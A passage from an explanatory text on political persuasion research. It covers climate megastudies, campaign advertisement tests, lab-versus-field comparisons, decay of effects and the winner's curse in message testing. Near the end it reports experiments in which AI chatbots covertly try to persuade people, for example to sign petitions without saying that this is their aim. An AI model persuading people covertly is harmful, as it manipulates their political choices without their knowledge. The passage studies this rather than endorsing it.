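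### Eleven climate treatments in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 treatments, chosen from 36 proposals, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Teams found about four fifths of the participants through online platforms and most of the others through convenience sampling or snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. Some national samples matched the population on age, gender, region and ethnicity, while others, including those from China and India, were not matched to it at all. The researchers excluded another 24,487 people who finished the survey but failed an attention check or a practice task.

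Each outcome had a different winner:

| Outcome | Best treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel closer in time and place | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate message | Frightening information about the consequences | 12.1 pp |
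| Trees planted (0 to 8) | None | No increase |

Participants could plant real trees by completing up to eight pages of tedious number-spotting. Several treatments reduced the number of trees planted, including the frightening information that had worked so well for sharing. These treatments also took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five treatments appeared to increase planting. That analysis was exploratory, however, and a long message would still take up the audience's time in a real campaign.

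Average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. The effects on belief were largest among people who were unsure. Policy support mostly rose among people with moderate or high belief, and the frightening information reduced policy support among those with low to moderate belief. The researchers had not measured beliefs before treatment, so they estimated these starting beliefs with a model.

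Vlasceanu and colleagues also offer a web tool for finding the best treatment in a particular country or group. In one of their examples, a message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But the 411 Romanian participants were divided among 12 conditions, about 34 in each. A 9% rise is only 6 or 7 points on the scale, and if the participants' answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. With 11 treatments and 63 countries, there are 693 such effects for each outcome, and some will be large by chance.

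A more credible finding, because it rests on far more people, is that the best treatments had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than worldwide. Someone who applied the American estimates to other countries would have overestimated the effects. The researchers defend their convenience samples by citing evidence that such samples estimate treatment effects well. The comparisons between MTurk and national samples described earlier support this, but only for Americans.

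### What 617 campaign advertisements had in common

Campaigns run similar tests on a smaller scale. In the 2018 and 2020 US elections, 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns paid the company Swayable to test video advertisements online. Each test compared several advertisements with a public service announcement on a topic such as texting while driving. Hewitt and colleagues obtained every Swayable experiment on candidate advertisements, whatever its result, so selective publication could not distort their averages.

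After each video, people rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers rescaled the answers to a range of 0 to 100 and used a random-effects meta-analysis to separate true differences between advertisements from noise.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | SD of true effects | 95% confidence interval for the SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
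| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The article's text gives the 2018 standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. These effects are changes in an average rating, although the article calls them percentage points. For the lower-level races of 2020, counting which side of the scale people were on gives an average effect of 1.5 percentage points, compared with a 1.2-point change in the average rating.

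Averaged over vote choice and favourability, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was about half the mean effect, so an advertisement could easily be 50% more or less effective than average. For vote choice in 2020, the ratio was only about 0.4.

To see whether a campaign could pick the better advertisements without testing them, research assistants coded each one for features such as tone, messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it cited facts. There were 39 opportunities to find a feature that predicted success in every set of elections where it was tested, and only one produced such a feature. In 2020, "pushier" advertisements, which told viewers more bluntly what to think, did better on favourability in both presidential and other races, but not consistently better on vote choice. Individual coders also agreed poorly on which advertisements were pushy, with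 a reliability of 0.22 out of 1.

The main features together explained up to 34% of the variation in effects on favourability and, according to the errata, up to 39% for vote choice. That is a fair amount within one set of elections, but the features associated with success changed between 2018 and 2020, so a 2020 campaign could not have made much use of the 2018 pattern.

### What testing is worth to a campaign

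Hewitt and colleagues simulated a US Senate campaign that can spend its media budget on airtime or on finding a better advertisement. Without testing, the campaign wins one vote for every $200 it spends on airtime. Producing an advertisement costs $15,000, and each survey participant costs $2.50. If true effects vary by half their mean, the campaign should spend about 10% to 13% of its budget on testing.

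| Media budget | Votes without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

The richer campaign gains proportionally more because it can afford to test more advertisements on more people. The researchers conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

These gains probably require much larger tests than campaigns were running. For example, a $5 million campaign that spent 10% on testing could make 15 advertisements and show each to about 7,000 people. Tests in the archive averaged between 348 and 717 people per advertisement, depending on the elections. The simulations also assume that, outside the survey, the differences between advertisements shrink by the same proportion as their average effect. The researchers say nobody has tested this assumption.

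### Practitioners' predictions

Professional judgement would cost less than testing, but it appears to be a poor substitute. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions by people who work in politics with predictions by the general public. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, the study used 172 written political messages, both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners were no better than the public.

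Expertise has improved predictions in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople, though all three groups expected larger effects than the experiment found. Academics also predicted the climate treatments' effects on American participants' beliefs and policy support more accurately than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting.

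Experts can also misjudge whether treatments that change one outcome will change another. The academics whom Voelkel and colleagues surveyed expected treatments that reduced partisan animosity to reduce support for violence too, with a correlation of 0.46 between the two sets of effects. The actual correlation was −0.02.

Noise in the experiments makes forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose messages have true effects with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an experiment estimates each with a standard error of 2 points. A forecaster who knew every true effect would be right only 65% of the time about which of two messages did better in the experiment.

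### Why the winner's estimate is too high

A message usually wins a test partly because it is good and partly because of luck. For instance, the people assigned to it may already have been more favourable. Luck raises or lowers every estimate, but it has usually raised the highest one.

In an invented case, a team tests 20 messages. Their true effects average 3 points with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate will be about

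3 + 1.87 × 2.24 = 7.2 points

Only one fifth of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between messages (1 out of 1 + 4). The team should therefore expect only a fifth of the winner's lead over the average to be real. Shrinkage makes this correction:

expected true effect = average + [true variance / (true variance + standard error²)] × (estimate − average)

For the winner, this gives 3 + [1 / (1 + 4)] × (7.2 − 3) = 3.8 points. A vote forecast based on the original 7.2 would be almost twice as large as one based on 3.8, even if the participants were a random sample of the electorate.

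The test was still useful, since a message chosen at random would have an expected effect of 3 points. Testing the same 20 messages on more people both finds better winners and exaggerates them less:

| Number of participants | Standard error | Winner's estimated effect | Winner's expected true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 2 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 times as many | 1 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 16 times as many | 0.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

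The best of the 20 messages has an expected effect of 4.9 points, so even a perfect test could not do better than that on average. Adding messages without making the estimates more precise increases the exaggeration in the winner's estimated effect. With 100 messages and a standard error of 2, the winner's estimate would average 8.6 points and its true effect 4.1.

How much to shrink an observed result depends on how much the messages' true effects vary. In the 2020 presidential advertising experiments, the standard deviation of the true effects was 0.34 points. If one advertisement's estimated effect had a standard error of 0.8 points (an assumed figure), an advertisement that scored 2 points above average would probably be only 0.3 points better than average. The effects of the treatments for partisan animosity varied much more, so the beer commercial's 10.5-point effect would shrink by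 only a few tenths of a point.

Researchers have to estimate the true variance, usually by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. In the invented case, that gives 5 − 4 = 1 on average, but with only 20 messages the estimate could easily be 0 or 3. Shrinkage towards a common average also makes less sense if one treatment is very different from the rest, such as a long conversation among short slogans. A simpler solution is to test the winner again on new people, since any luck that helped it win the first test won't affect the second estimate.

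The same bias can occur with a single message if researchers pay attention only to significant results. A message with a true effect of 3 points and a standard error of 2 would reach significance about a third of the time, and those significant estimates would average 5.2 points. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, warn against planning studies around such estimates. If the estimated effect in a small pilot is 4 points and the true effect is 1 point, the main study needs 16 times as many people as it would if the pilot estimate were correct.

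### When the ranking carries over

A test can rank messages correctly for the electorate even if it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. That is enough for a campaign that only wants to choose its best message, but someone forecasting votes also needs accurate effect sizes.

In some of the advertising archive's 2018 experiments, for example, people who saw the public service announcement were more likely to answer "no opinion" about a candidate, probably because they had never heard of the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues excluded those answers, which may have biased the average effect. But the share of "no opinion" answers did not differ between advertisements in the same experiment, so excluding them should not affect the advertisements' ranking.

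Rankings can also change when effect sizes barely do. Suppose two messages have effects of 3.1 and 3.0 points in a sample, but 2.9 and 3.0 points in the electorate. A campaign that chooses the message with the larger sample effect loses only 0.1 points in the electorate.

A costly reversal requires messages that appeal to different people. Suppose message A moves graduates by 6 points and nobody else, while message B moves everyone by 3 points. In a sample that is 70% graduates, A wins by 4.2 points to 3. In an electorate that is 40% graduates, B wins by 3 points to 2.4. (These figures are invented, but the microtargeting experiments found real advertisements that suited some people better than others.)

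The evidence on different samples is encouraging but indirect. Effects on MTurk correlated strongly with effects in national samples, but the experiments covered many topics, some with much larger effects than others. Ranking 20 similar messages about one topic is harder because their effects are closer together. In the advertising archive, the main patterns were similar for men and women and for supporters of different parties, although independents responded somewhat more.

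Rankings have also stayed similar over months. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed several studies that tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. They also point to the 2016 advertising study, in which seven advertisements had similar effects at different points in the campaign. But a ranking from one election may be a poor guide to another, because the value of features such as tone changes between elections.

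A winning message's advantage can disappear much sooner if it was due to chance. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that a COVID-19 message that had earlier raised people's intention to follow health advice had no significant effect when retested about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. The researchers suggest that the earlier result may have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime. The first explanation is what one would expect after picking a winner from several messages.

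Changing the outcome can disrupt a ranking more than anything else. Voelkel and colleagues correlated the 25 treatments' effects on different outcomes:

| Pair of outcomes | Correlation between effects |
|---|---|
| Rating of the other party's supporters and money given to one of them | 0.83 |
| Support for undemocratic practices and for undemocratic candidates | 0.75 |
| Partisan animosity and support for undemocratic candidates | 0.56 |
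| Partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 |
| Partisan animosity and support for partisan violence | −0.02 |

Noise probably weakened the correlation for violence, where the true differences were small. But the same people answered both questions in each pair. A group that happened to be friendlier to the other party would therefore have looked better on both, which can make a correlation too high.

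The 0.83 is evidence that a ranking based on ratings can predict which treatments make people more generous when real money is at stake. Hewitt and colleagues also cite a 2021 review by Daniel O'Keefe, which found that the messages that persuade best in surveys tend to do best on behavioural outcomes too. In the climate megastudy, however, the treatment that made people most willing to share a message reduced the number of trees they planted. A campaign that wants votes therefore has more reason to trust a ranking based on voting intentions than one based on how much people liked the advertisement or wanted to share it.

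## From a paid survey to a real campaign

Nearly every estimate discussed so far comes from people whom researchers paid to look at a message. A campaign has to find its own audience, and much of the electorate will never notice its messages. Even a survey experiment on a perfect random sample of voters can therefore overstate a message's effect in an election.

The psychologist Carl Hovland took up this problem in 1959, when he tried to reconcile experiments on attitude change with surveys of the effects of mass media. Part of his explanation was that an experiment exposes everyone to the message, while an ordinary audience chooses what to see. The political scientist John Zaller later divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People must first receive a message, which means both encountering it and taking it in, and then accept it:

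chance of being persuaded = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

A survey experiment nearly ensures that people receive a message, then measures the chance that they accept it. In Zaller's account, people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at resisting the ones they disagree with, because they know more counterarguments. A real campaign may therefore most easily reach voters who are among the hardest to persuade.

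### Reach, effect and duration

For a whole electorate, the calculation is

electorate-wide shift = share reached × effect among those reached × share of the effect that lasts until the vote

If a message reaches 30% of voters, moves those voters by 4 points and keeps half its effect until election day, the overall shift is 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.6 points. Multiplying the first two factors gives the intent-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not the person received it.

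A survey's average effect can be the wrong number for the second factor. In this invented electorate, attention to politics affects both who receives a message and how they respond to it.

| Attention to politics | Share of electorate | Chance of receiving the message | Effect if received (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 4 |
| High | 20% | 80% | 1 |

A survey that showed the message to a random sample would find an average effect of 4.2 points. Outside the survey, the message would reach 36% of voters, so a careful forecaster might multiply 4.2 by 0.36 and predict a shift of 1.5 points. The true shift before any decay is 1.0 points, because the people who receive the message move by an average of 2.9. If attentive people were instead easier to persuade, the forecast would be too low.

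Even a campaign that controls the channel may not reach everyone it targets. In the chatbot field experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40% of people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned universal basic income.

### The same facts in a survey and in the news

In *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, Barabas and Jerit (2010) compared three survey experiments with natural experiments that measured opinion before and after a real event. In two of the surveys, in March 2007, they told people that the trust fund for Medicare, the American health programme for older people, would run out in 2018 and Social Security's in 2040. That April, the programmes' trustees issued a report with nearly the same news, and the researchers counted 54 stories about it. In the third survey, in September 2008, they described a new citizenship test shortly before the government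 introduced it.

After each announcement, the researchers put the same questions to people who had not received the survey message. The table shows changes in percentage points, and positive numbers mean a change in the direction that the survey message produced. The middle column is the change among people likely to have seen the coverage minus the change among other people.

| Outcome | Survey experiment | Likely to have seen the news | Everyone, before to after |
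|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: Medicare, Polimetrix sample | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| Knowledge: Medicare, Knowledge Networks sample | 22 | 9 | 3 |
| Knowledge: citizenship test | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Beliefs: Medicare, Polimetrix sample | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Beliefs: Medicare, Knowledge Networks sample | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Beliefs: citizenship test | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. Only about 30% of the Polimetrix sample, and 27% of the citizenship sample, relied on a news source that had carried the facts. A 13-point effect on 30% of people would raise knowledge by 4 points overall, which is too little to detect reliably in a sample of 163. The results are consistent with the reach formula but too noisy to test it closely.

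Barabas and Jerit suspect that competing news also weakened the message among people who received it. Their main evidence is the gap between 22 and 9 points in the Knowledge Networks sample, which they say cannot be due to differences in exposure. But that survey had no question about news sources, so they treated college graduates as the exposed group, and many graduates must have missed the story. In the two samples that recorded people's news sources, the gaps were only 2 and 4 points.

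The evidence on beliefs is more worrying for anyone transporting an effect on opinion. The survey messages changed beliefs by 7 points on average, but the news changed them by only about 1 point, even among people likely to have seen it. Perhaps people can pick up a fact from the news without thinking through what it implies, whereas survey respondents have to give their opinion a few questions later. But the samples were small, so the three natural experiments had only a 38% to 54% chance of detecting belief effects as large as those in the surveys, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones.

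### Newspaper stories in a laboratory and at home

A survey and a news event differ in many ways. In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) removed some of these differences by randomly assigning 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, to a laboratory or a field experiment.

The researchers offered the laboratory group $30 to come to a university campus, where half of those who came read four articles from the local newspaper, the Tallahassee Democrat. In the field experiment, half the households received a free one-month Sunday subscription that included the same articles. The researchers then mailed a questionnaire to everyone in the field group. In total, 417 people (7%) came to the laboratory and 1,135 (19%) returned the questionnaire.

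Of the 17 outcomes, six showed a significant effect in the laboratory but not in the field, and one showed the reverse. For example, reading the four articles, which all contained criticism of Florida's governor, Rick Scott, lowered his approval from 32% to 23% in the laboratory. In the field, his approval was 26% without the subscription and 27% with it.

The laboratory effects were about 3 points larger on average, ignoring direction. Some of that gap may come from the smaller laboratory sample, because noise makes estimates larger in absolute terms. Even if the articles had no effect on anyone, the laboratory estimates would be about 1.4 points larger on average. But noise is a poor explanation for why the gap was close to zero on subjects that none of the articles covered and grew by about 2 points with each additional article that covered the subject.

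A close match between an article and a question may help participants guess what researchers are looking for, or bring a fresh argument to mind just as they answer. Both would inflate laboratory effects. Time may have mattered too. Four differences between laboratory and field were significant, and three of them disappeared when Jerit and colleagues looked only at people who returned the questionnaire within a week. But this left just 448 people in the field group, so some differences could have lost significance because the sample was smaller.

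The field estimates are intent-to-treat effects, so a subscriber who threw the paper away still counted as treated. The field experiment therefore cannot distinguish people who did not read the articles from people who read them and remained unpersuaded. In the laboratory, timers showed that most participants had at least opened the articles.

### Why other comparisons agree more closely

Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They narrowed about 80 articles and manuscripts to 12 pairs of laboratory and field studies that could be compared directly. Across 21 pairs of effects, the rank correlation was 0.73, so treatments with larger effects in the laboratory usually had larger effects in the field. Counting all 17 outcomes from the Tallahassee experiment instead of one lowers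 the rank correlation to 0.56. The article's *Errata* revised the ordinary correlation, corrected for noise, from 0.80 to 0.73.

Like the correlations between MTurk and national samples, this correlation is little help in estimating the size of an effect. The studies also covered very different subjects, and most came from economics. One pair compared how often Canadian students and temporary workers in Burkina Faso accepted bribes. Someone offered a bribe will notice it in either setting, but a voter can easily miss a newspaper article. Only two of the 12 pairs tested political messages, so the correlation comes mostly from treatments that people would notice.

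Coppock and Green also warn that researchers choose which pairs to run and publish. They show that leaving out two of eight hypothetical pairs could raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.76. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?* reports that a larger review by the psychologist Greg Mitchell, covering 217 comparisons, likewise found high agreement overall but large differences between fields of psychology. High average agreement across many topics is weak evidence that political messages work as well outside a survey as in one.

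### Forty-nine experiments on campaign contact

The largest body of field evidence on voting comes from Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They combined 40 existing studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own. Where possible, they estimated the effect on people whom the campaign had actually reached. These are the averages for the existing studies:

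| Election and timing | Average effect (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact within two months of election day | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

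Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the effect of contact close to a general election is zero. The first row's apparent precision comes largely from a single mail experiment, which has about 72% of the weight and an estimated effect of 0.01 points. Without that experiment, the average would be about 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That range includes the 0.8-point average effect of the 2020 presidential advertisements in Swayable's paid surveys. The field evidence rules out large effects, but it doesn't show that survey estimates this small are wrong.

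Canvassing tests acceptance more cleanly because canvassers know who opened the door and listened. The average effect in the eight existing studies of personal contact close to a general election was −2 points (standard error 1.7). Kalla and Broockman conducted their own studies with Working America, an organization that canvasses nationwide. Its canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. With the new results included, the average effect was 0.58 points (confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66).

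Poor canvassing probably does not explain such a small effect. The same organization had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, and it raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. Many general-election voters apparently received the message and did not accept it. A survey estimate corrected only for reach would still overstate the effect on these voters.

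### Party labels, prior information and rival messages

Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effects partly to party labels. Most American voters already agree with their party on the issues they care about, so another fact about a candidate rarely gives them a reason to switch. In primaries and ballot measures, voters have no party label to guide them. Party labels could also explain part of the gap between surveys and field experiments, because survey experiments often measure views on policies, while these field experiments mostly measured support for candidates.

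The North Carolina canvassers provided a small test when they handed out leaflets about two other races. The leaflets raised support by 0.18 SD in a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race and by 0.07 SD in the partisan race for governor. The effect was larger in the nonpartisan race, as expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Voters probably also knew less about the judges, which may explain the difference instead of party labels.

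Prior information should matter more as election day approaches, because by then voters have had weeks to learn from the news, and a leaflet may only repeat what they know. In one study of state legislative races, mailers raised support by 3.0 points when sent early in the campaign, but the same mailers raised it by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points when sent late. The late estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the mailers may have worked just as well both times.

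In Ohio in August and early September 2016, canvassing raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 SD, or about 6 percentage points by Kalla and Broockman's conversion. Its effect on the presidential race was close to zero. Later canvassing had no detectable effect on the Senate race but an effect of 0.06 SD, or nearly 3 points, on the presidential race. The later estimates come from comparing changes among people who were and were not canvassed, without random assignment. By then, Working America was also concentrating on voters who had seemed persuadable in its earlier experiments.

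That targeting may explain the later presidential effect. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that targeting based on experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting based on polls and intuition. Some groups can therefore be persuadable even when the average effect is near zero, although Kalla and Broockman found such groups only in some elections and only with large experiments during the campaign.

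Rival campaigns can both persuade voters without changing the election result, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one party's leaflets move readers 2 points towards it and the other party's leaflets move them 2 points back. An experiment that withheld the first party's leaflets from randomly chosen homes would still measure a 2-point effect, because both groups of homes would receive the other party's leaflets. Cancellation therefore cannot explain why individually randomized experiments find almost no effect.

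In the second, hearing one side makes the other side's message less effective. Kalla and Broockman cite James Druckman's finding that exposure to both sides of a debate limits and often eliminates framing effects, which are changes in opinion caused by emphasizing one aspect of an issue. A survey that presents only one side would then overstate the message's effect in a contested campaign, even among people who received it. But most of the primaries and ballot measures were competitive too, and campaign contact still seems to have worked in many of them. Kalla and Broockman infer that competition alone does not eliminate persuasion, and they think it does so when combined with party labels.

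### Contact rates, precision and local campaigns

Field experiments measure the effects of real campaigns, but their estimates are much noisier. When researchers compare everyone assigned to a visit with everyone else, they have to divide the difference by the contact rate to estimate the effect on people who were reached. This also divides the standard error by the contact rate. If canvassers reach 20% of their targets, the standard error becomes five times as large, and the experiment needs 25 times as many people to be as precise as one that reaches everyone.

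Kalla and Broockman reduced this problem with a placebo. Canvassers visited both groups and began with the same introduction. Half of the voters who came to the door then heard the political message and the rest heard something unrelated, so the researchers could compare only people who had answered. In a hypothetical experiment with 10,000 voters, an evenly divided electorate and a 20% contact rate, the placebo would cut the standard error from 5 percentage points to 2.2. An experiment of that size would still probably miss a 2-point effect, which could decide a close election.

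The placebo design estimates the effect on people who answer their doors, and in these experiments those people had also agreed to take surveys. Kalla and Broockman report that participants were fairly representative of the voters invited, but people who avoid both canvassers and surveys may respond differently. Experiments that randomize whole precincts and count official votes don't depend on who agrees to take a survey. Their average effect was −0.02 points, though precinct totals are too coarse to show which voters changed their minds.

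Each field experiment also belongs to a particular campaign, with its own candidates, targets and opponents, so applying its results to another election is a transport problem too. Twelve of the 23 estimates for ballot measures came from a single study of mail, and one organization did the canvassing in all nine of the new studies. An effect from a Philadelphia primary in which voters had no party label is a poor forecast for a national presidential race, even though real voters heard the message at their front doors.

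Most of these experiments also measure the effect of one more contact in a campaign that is already under way. A hundredth leaflet could be useless even if the first few had persuaded people. This is less of a problem for door-to-door canvassing, because most voters in the new studies had received no other persuasive visit. But no experiment of this kind can show what would happen if a candidate stopped campaigning altogether, changed position on a major issue or provoked the other side into spending more.

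## From an immediate answer to a later vote or act

The last factor in the calculation for a whole electorate is the share of an effect that lasts until people vote. Most survey experiments cannot measure this share because they ask for people's opinions minutes after the message and never contact them again. They also measure opinions rather than the votes or other actions a campaign wants.

### Op-eds after ten and thirty days

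The flat-tax op-ed described earlier was one of five that Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. The other four were about railway spending, climate change, veterans' health care and Wall Street. The researchers assigned about 3,570 MTurk workers to read one op-ed or none, and asked everyone the same questions immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days.

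The op-eds initially moved opinion on their own subjects by 0.28 to 0.70 SD and barely affected opinion on the others. About half of each effect remained after 10 days, and about the same amount remained after 30. If the effects had kept halving every 10 days, only an eighth would have been left by day 30. The researchers suggest that reading an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, which soon wears off, and also teaches people something, which lasts longer. That would produce this pattern, but they did not measure the two processes separately.

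A forecast depends heavily on the shape of the decay. Suppose a message has a 4-point effect 70 days before an election. If the effect halves every 10 days, 0.03 points will be left on election day, but if it falls by half and then stops falling, 2 points will be left. A 30-day study cannot show what happens by day 70. Chatbot studies suggest that effects continue to fade. Chen and colleagues found 57% of an effect left after five weeks, but a pilot by Velez and colleagues found under a fifth left nine weeks after the persuasion stopped. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found about a seventh left after a median of ten months.

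### Partisan news after one and two weeks

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with participants from the survey company Dynata. In 2017, people read an article about legalizing marijuana that appeared to come from either Fox News (against) or MSNBC (in favour). In 2021, others read articles or watched a video clip about breaking up large technology companies. The control groups saw material about food or grocery shopping.

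The Fox article on marijuana moved opinion by 0.13 SD at first, by about the same after a week, and by 0.21 SD after roughly two weeks. The increase is probably noise, since researchers looking for "sleeper effects", which grow with time, have mostly failed to find them. These participants had also chosen another article to read in the second week, which could have strengthened or weakened the original effect. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

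The table gives the results for technology companies, with effects in the direction each outlet argued for. One outcome was the number of companies, out of nine, that people wanted to break up. The other was an attitude index, in SD units.

| Format and outcome | Outlet | Effect at first | Effect a week later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, number of companies | MSNBC | 0.17 | 0.24 | 141% |
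| Articles, number of companies | Fox | 0.21 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Articles, attitude index | MSNBC | 0.03 | 0.06 | Too noisy to calculate |
| Articles, attitude index | Fox | 0.21 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Video, number of companies | MSNBC | 0.49 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Video, number of companies | Fox | 0.31 | 0.11 | 37% |
| Video, attitude index | MSNBC | 0.11 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Video, attitude index | Fox | 0.18 | 0.10 | 55% |

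Baum and colleagues' conclusion that even a brief exposure can change opinions for at least a week is true of some of these effects. Only two of the eight were statistically significant a week later, and anyone who looked only at those two would overestimate how long effects last. The four video effects kept about half their size on average, much like the op-ed effects. Even the largest, from the MSNBC video, is uncertain, because the confidence interval for its later effect runs from 0.05 to 0.40 companies, or 11% to 83% of the original estimate.

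### How dropout distorts the share left

Many participants never answer the later surveys. The op-ed experiment kept 84% of its MTurk workers after 10 days and 69% after 30. Baum and colleagues kept 61% in the marijuana experiment, 54% in the video experiment and 39% in the experiment with articles about technology companies.

Dropout can distort the estimated share of an effect that lasts, even if the message doesn't affect who drops out. Suppose a message moves half the sample by 6 points and the other half by 2, and everyone keeps half of the effect. If 90% of the more responsive people return but only 30% of the others do, the average effect among those who return is 2.5 points. Dividing this by the original average of 4 points gives 63% rather than the correct 50%. Comparing it with the immediate effect among the same people, which was 5 points, gives the correct share. Coppock and colleagues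 made this comparison by analysing only people who answered every survey. In the video experiment, the widths of the confidence intervals suggest that Baum and colleagues' initial estimates cover everyone and their later ones only those who returned.

A worse problem arises if the message affects who returns for the follow-up survey. In another invented experiment, half of each group are supporters who rate a policy 70, and half are opponents who rate it 30. The message has no lasting effect on these ratings. In the control group, 80% of each side return, so their average rating is 50. In the treated group, 85% of supporters return but only 75% of opponents, perhaps because the message annoyed them. The treated average is 51.3, which looks like a lasting effect of 1.3 points.

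Both groups in this example have an overall return rate of 80%, so comparing these rates would not reveal the problem. In the op-ed experiment, between 82% and 87% of each group returned after 10 days, and chance could explain the differences. Those similar rates are reassuring, but the kinds of people who returned may still have differed between groups. Researchers can weight the people who return to resemble the original sample, though this has the usual limits of weighting. They can also calculate how much the result would change under extreme assumptions about the people who left.

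Some studies measure persistence with fewer participants by using people's opinions before and just after a message to predict their opinions at the follow-up. If people who changed more at first still differ more later, the change appears to have lasted. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) uses this method alongside the usual comparison between groups, and notes that it can give a wrong result if something else affects the second and third answers but not the first. The researchers consider that unlikely because only minutes separated the first two answers. Random error in the first answer is harder to dismiss, because the second answer then contains extra information about what a person believed all along and can predict the third even if no persuasion lasted.

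### Whether repeated messages add up

A campaign can replace a fading effect by repeating its message, but nobody knows how much each repetition adds. Baum and colleagues tried to find out by randomly assigning some people an article in each of two weeks. Each of the nine combinations of articles had at most 148 people. The confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from about −5 to 5.7 times the effect of one.

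They calculate that even if a second Fox article worked as well as the first, detecting the difference between one article and two would take about 12,000 people in a simplified experiment with three groups, or 36,000 with all nine combinations. In the earlier studies they review, a second exposure added less than the first or nothing.

Decay limits how much the effects of repeated messages can add up, even if each message is as effective as the last. If people see one message a week for ten weeks and each moves them by 2 points, the total effect at the end is less than 20 points because the earlier effects have partly faded.

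| What happens to each effect | Total effect just after the tenth message |
|---|---|
| It never fades | 20 points |
| It falls by half within a week, then stays there | 11 points |
| It halves every week | 4 points |

In the last case, the total would stay close to 4 points however long the campaign ran. Multiplying a survey effect by the number of times people will see a message therefore requires two assumptions the survey did not test: that effects do not fade, and that the tenth message works as well as the first.

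### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults from Prolific, some of whom took part in both. Each participant was randomly matched with one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most then had a text conversation with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth talked to a model about a neutral subject instead. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

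Participants counted as having signed a petition only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and pressed a button. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used some newer models, two new petitions, and prompts designed to get people to act, so the larger effect has no single clear cause.

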